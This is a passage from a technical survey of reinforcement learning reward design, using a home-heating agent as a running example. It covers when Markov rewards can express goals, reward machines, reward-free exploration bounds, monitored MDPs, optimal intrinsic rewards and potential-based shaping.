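Abel and colleagues find the same problem in a grid where the agent can choose any direction but should always keep moving in it. The agent's position doesn't show which way it moved before, so a reward based only on position and action can't depend on whether the agent has changed direction.

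Adding the relevant history to the state solves both problems. If the state in room 2 includes whether room 1 is already heated, the reward can be +1 for doing the opposite. A reward machine does this systematically, using a fixed number of internal states to track whatever part of the history the reward depends on. For the two-room task, it only has to store whether room 1 is heated. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes it as keeping enough memory to make the reward Markov again, so that standard algorithms can use it. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) adds the machine's state to the agent's observation for the same purpose.

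Other tasks need much more memory. With two actions and ten possible temperature readings, there are 20 action-reading pairs each minute and about ten trillion possible histories after ten minutes. A learner that treated each history as a separate state would almost never see the same state twice, so it could not learn from repetition. Abel and colleagues give this growth in the number of histories as one of their reasons for studying Markov rewards.

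Their other main example is a task that requires a particular action in a state the agent can never reach under the desired policy. For instance, an owner might insist that the agent would open a window at 40 °C, in a house that never gets above 25 °C. A policy that would open the window produces exactly the same histories as one that wouldn't. No Markov reward can distinguish the two policies, and neither can a reward with perfect memory or a utility function over histories. The example shows a limit of judging policies by what happens, and it gives utility no advantage over reward.

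Inexpressible tasks turned up in nearly every setting that Abel and colleagues tested. For each of many small environments, most of them with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and checked which sets Markov rewards could express. Fewer sets were expressible as the acceptable policies became less alike. The fractions depend on the environments chosen, and the experiment did not allow extra memory in the state. Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that a designer can use to check in advance whether a task is expressible. It computes how often each policy visits each state, turns the task into a list of inequalities, and solves these for the rewards or reports that no solution exists. It runs in polynomial time, so its running time does not grow exponentially with the size of the environment.

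The designer also has to know the environment. Abel and colleagues prove that two environments can each have a reward function that expresses a given task, even though no single reward function expresses it in both.

### The axioms behind the reward hypothesis

Sutton's reward hypothesis is about all goals, so testing it requires a definition of a goal. Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories, without reference to any particular environment. They count one policy as better than another if the histories it produces are always preferable from some point on. They prove that a Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms.

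Four of the axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

- Completeness: for any two prospects, the goal ranks one above the other or counts them as equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same chance of some third prospect does not change which is better.
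- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four axioms guarantee a utility function whose expected value ranks all the prospects, and they are also enough to construct a history-dependent reward. Bowling and colleagues define this reward as the utility of the history including the latest step minus the utility of the history before it. This is Armstrong's idea again, but it needs no default policy because every partial history already has a utility. However, the reward may require a complete memory of the past, which a limited agent or observer does not have.

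The fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference, removes the need for memory. Take any two futures, A and B, and put the same step t in front of each. The axiom requires the difference in utility between them to change by a factor γ(t) that depends only on t:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

The factor lies between 0 and 1 and acts as a discount rate that can vary from step to step. If B is the empty future, with utility 0, the equation becomes

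u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A)

where r(t) is the utility of the single step t. This is the ordinary formula for a return, with r(t) as a Markov reward.

Under this axiom, an earlier step can shrink or cancel the difference between two futures but cannot reverse it. The two-room task breaks the axiom because the owner prefers to skip room 2 after heating room 1, but prefers to heat room 2 after skipping room 1.

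Armstrong's counterexample, on the other hand, satisfies all five axioms if a finite history scores 0 when it contains only a and −1 when it contains b. The designer can set r(a) = 0, γ(a) = 1, r(b) = −1 and γ(b) = 0. Nothing after the first b counts, so the total is −1 however late that b comes. The reward needs no memory and does not grow. The utility function was hard to translate because the discount rate was fixed below 1. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, had found a similar problem in a small example with ordinary-looking utilities for several paths. A three-state model with a fixed discount rate, fitted to some of the paths, ranked two others in the wrong order.

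The truth of the reward hypothesis therefore depends on whether every reasonable goal satisfies the axioms, and some plausible goals do not. For example, suppose the owner wants as much comfort as possible while keeping the average heating bill to £5. Plan X gives 10 units of comfort for £8, and plan Y gives 4 units for £5. Y is better because X exceeds the limit. Now mix each plan half and half with a plan that gives no comfort and costs nothing. The mixture with X gives 5 units of comfort for £4 on average, and the mixture with Y gives 2 units for £2.50. Both are within the limit, so the mixture with X is now better, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show that goals of this type, which researchers model as constrained decision processes, can also violate continuity.

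An owner who puts safety strictly first, so that no amount of comfort could justify even a tiny extra risk of fire, also violates continuity. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) identify a condition under which such preferences need a two-number reward, in which the second number only breaks ties in the first. Abel and colleagues point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can only encode goals whose parts are always comparable and measurable on one scale. No reward function can therefore represent the preferences of someone who cannot rank justice against mercy and doesn't regard them as equal either.

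Risk aversion can break the fifth axiom. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1, and its designer strongly dislikes variation in the total. The best choice is the opposite of the first number, so that the total is always 1. A policy cannot do this if its state does not include the first number. Bowling and colleagues note that adding information to the state solves the problem. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) studies risk-sensitive and multi-objective tasks more generally, and derives exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express them.

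### Form and location

All but one of these limits concern the function's form. Discounting at a fixed rate, leaving out the history and using a single number restrict what a reward can express wherever the calculation happens. In version A of the heating agent, the box on the wall could log every action and reading and send the change in expected utility each minute. In version B, the agent could have a reward function that depends only on the current temperature. The box would then compute something closer to a utility function over histories than the agent would. Everitt and colleagues, like Lu and colleagues, treat a reward supplied by the environment as a special case of a computed one.

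The exception is an owner who requires the agent to act a certain way at high temperatures that the house never reaches. This is a requirement on the policy itself, so no function over histories can express it, whatever its form and wherever it is computed.

Where the function is computed matters indirectly, because it affects what information the function can use. When a designer holds the preferences and sends the rewards, Bowling and colleagues apply the same five axioms to histories of the designer's observations, which may include things the agent never observes. For example, if the agent's only thermometer is in the hall, a box with a second thermometer in the nursery can reward the agent for keeping a baby warm, but the agent cannot compute that reward itself. Conversely, a box that receives only temperatures cannot penalize the agent for switching the heater on and off too often.

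Storing the memory in the box does not give the learner access to it either. In the two-room task, a learner whose state includes only "room 2" lacks information that its reward depends on, like the animal that could not sense its own hunger. This is true even if the box always sends the right reward.

In both version A and version B, the agent learns its reward at every step. The forum post *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* instead considers an agent that can estimate its reward only by running an experiment, which may have drawbacks. For example, a heating agent might have to wake the owner to ask whether the room is comfortable, so it would have to decide when the answer is worth the disturbance.

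## What changes when the learner can evaluate the function itself

Q-learning needs only the rewards for steps it has already taken. A learner that can also evaluate the reward function on other states has more options. Computing the reward inside the agent does not guarantee this access, and an agent can also have it when the reward is computed outside, if it has a description of the function. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (*Reward Machines*, 2020) point out that programmers usually write the reward function and then give it to the learner as a black box. They see less reason to hide the reward function from the learner than to hide the workings of the environment.

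Suppose a meeting room has 100 settings, from ten temperatures and ten light levels. The agent earns a reward of 1 for 20 °C at light level 3, and 0 for the other 99 settings. If it only receives the reward signal, each zero rules out one setting and gives no information about which of the others is right. The agent needs about 50 trials on average to earn its first reward, and may need 100. An agent that can evaluate the function can run it on all 100 settings in software and find the right one without any trials in the room.

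An agent that can evaluate the function can avoid trial and error only if it knows what its actions do. If the control panel has 100 unlabelled buttons, the agent can work out that 20 °C at level 3 is best, but not which button produces it, so it may still have to press them all. Once it has learned what the buttons do, it can press the right one immediately if the owner changes the target to 22 °C at level 5 and gives it the new function. An agent that only receives the reward signal has to search again, even if it remembers what every button does.

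### Planning, relabelling and using the function's structure

The most direct use of the reward function is planning. The agent predicts where each possible sequence of actions would lead, evaluates the function at the predicted states, and picks the sequence with the highest total. The board game Go suits this approach because its rules determine the effect of every move. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes the reward for the Go program AlphaGo as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 at every earlier step. It is not always clear when a game of Go has ended and who has won, so the programmers used a version of the rules that gives a computable score for any game, which lets a program score games it has only simulated.

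Planning can also uncover rewards that the designer didn't intend. If the heating agent's model of the room includes the lamp next to the thermometer, the agent can work out that the lamp would earn a reward without ever having switched it on. (Whether it would also use the function to judge a plan to alter that function depends on its design.)

A learner that has no model of its environment can still apply the function to its own past. Hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, does this for agents that pursue many different goals. An agent that never reaches its goal gets no reward and so learns very little. As *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) explains, the method takes a stored attempt, replaces the original goal with one that the agent actually reached, and recomputes the reward. Suppose the heating agent had a target of 20 °C, but the evening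 ended at 19 °C:

| Step | Reward for a target of 20 °C | Recomputed for 19 °C | Recomputed for 18 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 °C to 18 °C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 18 °C to 19 °C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The failed evening is now a successful example of reaching 19 °C. The agent can learn from it only if the target is one of its inputs. Whether this helps it reach 20 °C depends on how it stores what it learns. A neural network can apply what it learns about one target to similar targets. If the agent kept a separate table of estimates for each target, the recomputed rewards would help only on evenings when the owner asked for 19 °C.

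A box that only checks for 20 °C cannot supply rewards for other goals. According to *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026), substituting goals requires access to the reward function for every goal the learner might use, and the original goal must not affect how the environment responds to actions. Hindsight experience replay also assumes that each goal has a yes-or-no reward and that a known function maps each state to the one goal it achieves. The paper studies settings in which these last two assumptions fail.

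Relabelling doesn't remove the need to explore. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) notes that the chance of reaching a goal by random exploration falls exponentially with the goal's distance from the start, so an agent with a distant goal may learn only from failures. Researchers still build on the method. *GCHR* (2025), for instance, starts from the same kind of relabelling, substituting goals the agent reached later in the same attempt.

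Toro Icarte and colleagues also let the learner use the function's internal structure, by giving it access to a reward machine and its memory states. In one example, an agent earns a reward for fetching coffee and taking it to an office. The machine changes state when the agent gets the coffee. If the agent walks into the office without coffee, an ordinary learner finds out only that this earned nothing. A learner with access to the machine can also compute what the same step would have earned with coffee in hand. It therefore learns the way to the office before it has found any coffee.

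Toro Icarte and colleagues call this method counterfactual experiences for reward machines, or CRM. After every real step, it gives the learner one experience for each state of the machine. In the earlier task of heating exactly one of two rooms, the agent would learn from one visit to room 2 what its action earns both when room 1 is heated and when it is cold. Two visits, one for each action, would cover all four cases.

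Their experiments test the effect of access fairly directly. The comparison learners had the same reward function and could observe the machine's current state, but they received the reward only for that state. CRM outperformed them in every experiment. In one task, a simulated robot with six joints had to run back and forth between two points and earned a reward of 1,000 for each lap. By the end of training with CRM, the robot averaged 9 laps in 1,000 steps. The comparison learner did no better than chance, even after running for 30 million steps, which took more than three days.

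A second method, which learns a separate skill for each change in the machine's state, averaged about 6 laps. It often learned faster than CRM at first but settled on worse policies, because each skill is trained only to reach the next subgoal. The robot ran at full speed to the turning point, overshot it, and lost time slowing down.

CRM helps most when the imagined experiences contain rewards that the real ones lack. In another task, the robot had to pass a series of markers and received the reward of 1,000 only at the last one. Imagining a different machine state did not bring the robot any closer to that reward, and CRM performed unreliably. The skill-based method did best because it rewards the robot for reaching each marker.

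Access to the function reduces the number of trials needed but can require a lot of computation. In a grid world modelled on Minecraft, the comparison learner took 0.9 minutes on one task and CRM took 6.3. With all ten tasks, the times were 1.3 and 49.2 minutes. The extra computation is worthwhile for a real robot or heating system, where each trial takes time and may cause damage.

Reward machines also depend on detectors that recognise events such as "the agent has the coffee". Toro Icarte and colleagues assumed that these detectors never make mistakes and left open the more realistic case in which they do. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) addresses that case.

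### What it costs to learn without knowing the reward

Despite these gains, many theoretical analyses treat the reward function as known, on the grounds that learning it takes little extra data. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) explains why. To learn where its actions lead, an agent must try each of them many times in every state that matters, and the same visits reveal the rewards. Suppose a faulty switch turns the heater on half the time, and each outcome has a fixed reward. The agent needs to see each outcome only once to learn its reward, but after 100 tries its estimate of the switch's reliability still has a standard error of 0.05. The meeting room with known settings is different because the agent already knows what its actions do and has only the reward left to learn.

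These analyses measure sample complexity, the number of episodes a learner needs to find a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. The environment has S states and A actions, each episode lasts H steps, and each reward lies between 0 and 1. For a single reward function fixed in advance, Jin and colleagues give a sample complexity of SAH²/ε², ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, so halving ε quadruples the number of episodes needed.

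They then consider a learner that gets the reward function only after it has finished exploring. During exploration it observes states and actions but no rewards. Afterwards it can no longer act in the environment, and it has to compute a good policy for any reward function it is given. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. For each state and time step, the learner gives itself an artificial reward for being in that state at that time, and learns policies that get it there.
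2. It picks among these policies at random and records what happens.
3. It counts how often each action led from one state to another, and uses the counts to estimate the probabilities.
4. Once it receives a reward function, it plans with these estimates.

The learner can ignore any states that are almost impossible to reach, because they hardly affect the expected reward of any policy. Jin and colleagues prove that about S²AH⁵/ε² episodes are enough when ε is small, and that no algorithm can succeed with fewer than about S²AH²/ε². Not knowing the reward during exploration therefore increases the number of episodes needed by a factor of S.

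To see where this factor comes from, suppose an action can lead to any of 100 rooms. If the learner knows the reward in each room, it only has to estimate one number, the action's average reward. If it could be given any reward function later, it has to accurately estimate the probability of reaching each of the 100 rooms. The proof of the lower bound uses many copies of a similar situation.

Later work made the bounds more precise. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, proved that reward-free learning takes at least about S²AH³/ε² episodes if the effects of actions can change from one time step to the next. An algorithm by Ménard and colleagues had already reached this number in 2021. In the same setting, the current guarantees are:

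| What the learner knows while exploring | Episodes, leaving out constants and most logarithms |
|---|---|
| One reward function | SAH³/ε² |
| M reward functions | SAH³ log M/ε² |
| Only that the reward will come from a limited set | SAH³/ε² + S²AH⁴/ε |
| Nothing about the reward | S²AH³/ε² |

*Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) gives the result for M known functions. Learning 100 tasks separately would take 100 times as many episodes as learning one. Learning them together takes about 4.6 times as many, the natural logarithm of 100, because what the learner finds out about the environment applies to every task. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares separate learning with reward-free exploration, which needs the same number of episodes however many tasks there are. If we ignore powers of H, reward-free exploration needs fewer episodes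 than separate learning once there are more tasks than states.

Ridel and Cohen's guarantee for a limited set has an extra term, S²AH⁴/ε, which is SHε times as large as the main term. With 100 states, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, it is 100 times as large. Knowing the functions in advance can therefore matter a great deal at ordinary levels of accuracy. However, both guarantees are for particular algorithms, and a better algorithm might avoid the extra term without knowing the functions.

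The extra factor of S also depends on treating every state as unrelated to the others. In *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022), Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues study linear environments, in which d numerical features describe each combination of state and action. Their reward-free algorithm needs about d²H⁵/ε² episodes. They prove that even a learner that knows the reward needs at least about d²H²/ε² episodes, so knowing the reward does not improve the dependence on d.

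### Rewards the learner cannot always observe

*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the agent observes a reward after every step. The environment still produces one each time, but the agent cannot always observe it. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Taylor and Bowling, 2025) gives the example of a human supervisor who rewards an agent and then leaves. The agent stops observing rewards, but its task is still to do what the supervisor would have rewarded. If it treated each missing reward as a zero, it would learn that nothing it does in the supervisor's absence matters.

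The framework adds a second process, the monitor, which has its own states and responds to the agent's actions. At each step, the monitor shows the agent either the environment's reward or a symbol that means "unobserved". It can also give a negative reward of its own, for instance when the agent asks for feedback. The agent aims to maximise the discounted sum of the environment's rewards and the monitor's, including environment rewards it never observes.

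Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Beyond Optimism*, illustrate the difficulty with a corridor that has a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. The agent starts one cell from the left end. It can observe a coin's value only if it first pushes a button, which reduces its total reward. The best policy is to collect the large coin without pushing the button, since the reward counts whether or not the agent observes it. But the agent has to push the button at some point to find out which coin is worth more.

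Many exploration methods rely on optimism, meaning the agent assumes that an untested option is very good until experience shows otherwise. In the corridor, an optimistic agent takes the left coin because it is closer. The agent doesn't observe the reward, so it has no reason to lower its estimate, and it takes the left coin again. It never pushes the button because doing so carries a known penalty.

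*Beyond Optimism* solves this by separating exploration from estimates of reward. The agent learns to quickly reach every combination of state and action, and regularly goes to the one it has tried least often. It can always observe whether it has arrived, even when the reward is hidden, so it eventually pushes the button and discovers the value of the large coin.

Parisi and colleagues tested this method in small grid worlds where the large coin was worth 1 and the small ones 0.1. They used five monitors. One hid each nonzero reward with probability one half. The others gave a penalty of 0.2 for observing a reward, and some of them also required the agent to find a button, choose the right expert or perform a sequence of actions. The researchers ran each method 100 times, and only the new method found the best policy in the vast majority of runs for every environment and monitor. Optimism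 worked best when the environment was predictable and every reward was visible, but it failed even with the monitor that hid rewards at random.

The proof that this method eventually finds the best policy depends on the agent being able to observe each reward in at least some circumstances. Kazemipour and colleagues removed this restriction in 2025. Their agent is optimistic where it can get feedback but pessimistic where feedback never comes. For example, if it has gone left many times without ever observing the outcome, it stops going left because the outcome could be a snake. They prove that the agent converges to a minimax-optimal policy, which is the best policy if the rewards the agent can never observe are as bad as possible. They also give the first bound on how much experience an agent needs in this framework.

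Because of this caution, an agent can miss good outcomes. If the owner of the heated room never gives feedback on temperatures above 22 °C, a pessimistic agent avoids 23 °C even if the owner would like it. An agent that could evaluate the owner's reward function could compute the reward at 23 °C instead of guessing.

These methods keep separate estimates for each state, which is impractical in large environments. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) instead uses function approximation, so the agent can generalise from states where it observes rewards to states where it does not. In the heating example, the agent could use the owner's feedback at 21 °C and 22 °C to estimate the reward at 23 °C.

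### Fitting a model of an external reward

A learner without access to the reward function can fit a model of the function and evaluate that model at imagined states. Researchers often do this, for instance with reward models trained on human feedback. Once the agent in the meeting room has found the rewarded setting, it can predict the reward for every setting as accurately as an agent that had the function from the start, but by then it may have made 100 trials.

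The model can replace the function only if its inputs include whatever the reward depends on. An agent with only the hall thermometer could not reliably model a reward based on the nursery thermometer. The agent also needs data from the states its plans might lead to, or a sound way to generalise to them. Suppose an agent has ratings only for temperatures between 15 °C and 20 °C, and they rise steadily. A straight line through these ratings wrongly predicts that 35 °C is better still, so an agent that plans with this model will choose 35 °C.

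Exploration may not correct such mistakes either. In the experiments in *Beyond Optimism*, every learner, including those that failed, fitted a reward model and used it to fill in missing rewards. The failed learners' models were inaccurate at first, which led them away from the places where they could have observed rewards and improved the models. Even an accurate model becomes outdated if the owner changes the target, and the agent then needs new ratings.

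Jin and colleagues' argument covers the favourable case, in which the learner must visit every important state many times anyway and observes the rewards as it does so. The learner can then model the reward with little extra experience, so having the function itself helps little. It helps much more if the agent already knows what its actions do, if trials are expensive, or if the rewards are hard to observe.

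Sometimes there is no function to give the learner. Toro Icarte and colleagues argue for access on the grounds that someone has to program the reward. Mathewson replies, in effect, that people program simulated environments but not the world, and that they can often recognise good behaviour even when they can't write a rule for it. The owner of the meeting room may know that a setting feels right only after sitting in the room. An agent can learn a function from such judgements and evaluate it for any setting, but the result is a guess for settings the owner has never tried.

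## Why a limited learner may do better on a reward other than its designer's objective

The designer of a heating agent usually rewards it for what the owner wants, a room at 20 °C. An agent that starts in a cold room then gets no reward until the room reaches that temperature. If the designer also rewarded each degree of warming, the agent might learn faster how to heat the room, even though the owner doesn't care about 18 or 19 °C for their own sake. The designer would then have deliberately chosen a reward that differs from the objective.

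### The optimal reward problem

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) turned this idea into a search problem modeled on evolution. Evolution selects animals for reproductive success, but animals learn from rewards for eating, drinking and exploring. The framework therefore separates fitness, which scores an agent's whole life, from the reward the agent learns from. If a person builds the agent, fitness is the designer's objective.

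Let A be a learner, R a set of reward functions it could use, P a probability distribution over environments, and F the fitness function, which assigns a number to each complete history. The optimal reward function is

r* = arg max E[F(h)] over all r in R, with M ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), M⟩

Here M is an environment drawn from P, and ⟨A(r), M⟩ is the distribution of histories that result when A learns in M with reward function r. To estimate the score of one reward function, a researcher draws an environment, runs the agent in it for a full lifetime, computes F for the resulting history, and averages over many such runs. The researcher repeats this for other reward functions and keeps the one with the best score. F is a utility function over histories, but the agent never evaluates it.

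If R includes a reward equal to fitness, r* cannot score lower than that reward, because r* is defined as the highest-scoring reward in R. Whether r* scores higher depends on the learner and its environments.

### Thirst, boxes and a moving worm

Both experiments in the 2009 paper use a Q-learning agent with γ = 0.99 in a 6 × 6 grid divided by barriers into four areas. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, and sometimes a random one. For each reward function, Singh and colleagues tried several learning rates and amounts of random exploration and kept the best result.

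In the first experiment, one corner holds food and another holds water, and the corners differ between environments. Eating relieves hunger for one step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to fitness. Drinking adds nothing, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. The agent lives for 75,000 steps.

The researchers searched 3,240 reward functions, each assigning a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being only hungry, 1.0 for being only thirsty and 0.5 for being neither. A hungry agent therefore received 0.04 less per step when it was also thirsty, although fitness does not include thirst. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst in a hungry agent, and scores were highest when the penalty was 0.04. With some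 reward functions, the agent stayed free of thirst for much longer but ate too seldom.

In the second experiment, two closed boxes contain food. When the agent opens a box, it has one step to eat before the food escapes. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 per step, and a closed box always has food. Each meal adds 1 to fitness. In one condition the agent lives for 10,000 steps and food is always available. In the other it lives for 20,000 steps, but the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000. The search covered 54,000 reward functions based on hunger and the state of the boxes. Singh and colleagues listed the winners in a longer paper in 2010:

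| Situation | Best reward, food throughout | Best reward, food in second half only |
|---|---|---|
| Just eaten, other box open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, other box closed | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box just opened, other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box just opened, other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
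| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

The best fitness-based rewards did not depend on the boxes. In the first condition, they were 0.7 when the agent had eaten and −0.005 otherwise. In the second, they were 0.5 and −0.01.

Both of the best rewards make opening a box worthwhile even when it is empty. In the second condition, the agent with the best reward spent the first half of its life opening boxes and learning the way between them, so it could feed at nearly its full rate as soon as food appeared. The agent with the fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes leads to food. It also tended to wait by one box for it to close, while the agent with the best reward ran back and forth and ate from both. The researchers plotted the scores for both experiments without listing them, but reported significant differences between types of reward (p < 10⁻⁵).

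The simplest fitness-based reward, which gives 0 whenever the agent is hungry, did much worse than one that gives a small negative number, although both have the same best policy. Singh and colleagues attribute this to exploration. The agent's estimates start near 0. If each hungry step gives −0.005 and the discount factor is 0.99, the estimate for an action that never leads to food drifts towards −0.005/(1 − 0.99) = −0.5, so untried actions look better. With a reward of 0, that estimate stays near 0, and the agent has no reason to prefer untried actions.

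The best reward changed between the two conditions, but so did the agent's lifetime and when food appeared, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of lifetime. Lifetime alone could still change which reward is best. Suppose a heating agent can either keep a room tolerable from the start, which is worth 1 unit an hour to the owner, or spend 100 hours learning a better schedule, which is worth nothing during that time and 3 units an hour afterwards. Over 120 hours, the simple method is worth 120 units and the better schedule 60. Over 200 hours, they are worth 200 and 300. A reward that steers the agent to the simple method is therefore better for lifetimes below 150 hours and worse for longer ones, although the owner's objective is the same.

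The 2010 paper adds an experiment with listed scores. A simulated bird lives for 10,000 steps in a 3 × 3 grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of another. The bird can't see the worm until it reaches it. It learns a model of its environment from experience and plans with that model, on the false assumption that its current observation contains everything relevant. The reward functions combine a reward for eating with a reward for "inverse recency":

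r = β₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same state. These were the average scores over 200 environments:

| Reward | β₁ | β₂ | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Equal to fitness | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than a bird that moved at random. It got stuck because its model predicted worms where it had found them before. The best reward kept the bird moving through all three corridors, though it did not correct the model.

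### The agent's limits

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, attribute these gains to the agent's limits. They argue that a designer should often give a limited agent a goal that differs from the designer's own, and that the right goal depends on what limits the agent.

Their first experiment varies how many steps ahead the bird plans. The bird can now see the worm, but from some squares it needs to look 8 steps ahead to reach a reward. A bird that is 5 steps from the worm and plans 3 steps ahead expects 0 reward from every plan, so it moves at random. For each depth from 0 to 9, Sorg and colleagues searched for the best mixture of the eating and recency rewards. At depth 0 the bird does not plan, so the reward makes no difference. At depths 8 and 9, the eating reward alone already produces the best behaviour. At the depths in between, the best mixture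 helps greatly, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

Three other experiments test agents with inadequate models. One repeats the hidden-worm task over longer runs. In another, the bird must cross or avoid a dark room, where it cannot tell two squares apart. In the third, a fan blows the bird away from the worm, but the bird's model leaves out the connection between the worm's position and the wind. In the last two experiments, the reward can include a bonus for actions the bird has rarely tried and a penalty for going where its model makes errors.

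| Worms eaten per 10,000 steps | Random actions | Reward equal to objective | Best internal reward | Agent without the limit, or best detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden worm | 60 | 0.09 | 745 | 1,153 |
| Dark room | 44 | 138 | 895 | 903 |
| Fan | 18 | 335 | 806 | 826 |

The bird rewarded only for eating kept entering and leaving the dark room on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. When its reward also included a penalty for model errors, it took the long way round. The rewards found for the dark room and the fan also worked well when the researchers swapped them between the two environments, so in this case they did not depend on the details of one environment. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* later found that learned rewards could also carry over to changed dynamics and different learners.

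The fifth experiment used Acrobot, a standard test in which a two-jointed arm has to swing its tip above a line. The objective was to take as few steps as possible over 50 attempts. A learner given an internal reward of about −0.1 plus the height of the tip did better than one given the objective reward of −1 per step, at every level of detail in the value estimates except the coarsest.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits gains nothing from a separate internal reward. If "without limits" means that the agent follows the policy with the highest expected score on the objective, this is true by definition, because no other policy can score higher. Such an agent would have to explore optimally from its first step, so a Q-learner that would eventually find the best policy is still limited if its lifetime ends first. Singh and colleagues quote a similar conclusion from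 the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels: an agent that fully understood the world would do best by maximising its expected number of descendants, but an agent without that understanding does better if it values intermediate actions such as eating.

The designer's limits also matter, because someone has to find the better reward. Testing each of the 54,000 reward functions in the boxes experiment for just one 10,000-step lifetime takes 540 million steps. A single agent given that many steps in a fixed environment might learn the best policy from a fitness-based reward. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues call the existing results "weak mitigation" because they establish only that better reward functions exist. The search is easier to justify if many agents can use the result, as in evolution. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh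 (2010) reduce the need for a separate search by adjusting the reward during the agent's lifetime.

### Potential-based shaping

A designer who adds rewards to speed up learning risks changing what the agent learns. Suppose a room can be at 18, 19 or 20 °C. Heating raises the temperature by a degree, and switching the heater off lets it fall back to 18 °C. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching 20 °C, which ends the episode. If the designer adds 0.9 for each arrival at 19 °C and the discount factor γ is 0.9, going straight from 18 °C to 20 °C gives a return of 0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. Repeatedly warming the room to 19 °C and letting it cool gives 0.9/(1 − 0.81), or about 4.7, so the agent's best policy is now to never reach 20 °C.

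In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to avoid this. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following reward for a move from s to s′:

added reward = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole history, the potentials cancel except at the ends. If Φ is bounded and is 0 wherever an episode ends, the total added reward is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent can't change that number, so the best policies stay the same. In the example, let the potential be 1 at 19 °C and 0 at the other two temperatures:

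| Temperature and action | Original reward | Added reward | Best return before | Best return after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 °C, heat | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 18 °C, off | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 19 °C, heat | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 19 °C, off | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0.81 | −0.19 |

At 19 °C, both returns fall by 1, so heating is still better by 0.19. Warming the room to 19 °C and letting it cool again no longer brings a gain, because the agent earns 0.9 for warming it and loses 1 a step later, which discounting reduces to 0.9. But a learner that starts at 18 °C now gets 0.9 for its first correct action instead of nothing.

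The theorem is about the best policy, which a limited agent may not follow. For an agent that plans d steps ahead, the added rewards sum to γᵈΦ(s_d) − Φ(s₀), where s_d is the state in which the plan stops. The agent therefore favours plans that stop in states with high potential. At 18 °C, an agent that plans one step ahead is indifferent between heating and doing nothing under the original reward, but it chooses to heat under the shaped one. Chess programs similarly score the positions where they stop looking ahead. *Optimal Rewards Versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (Sorg et al., 2011) shows that, for many planning agents, some reward function can reproduce the effect of any such scoring rule, but some reward functions have effects that no scoring rule can reproduce.

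Potential-based rewards are too restrictive for some limited agents. Singh and colleagues note that such rewards are equivalent to different starting estimates in Q-learning, and that further learning gradually removes their influence. In the boxes experiment, a shaping reward would have to keep the agent opening empty boxes for 10,000 steps. The bird that can't see the worm needs to keep exploring for its whole life. Its best internal reward works by changing which policy is best according to its faulty model.

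### Recent tests of added and searched rewards

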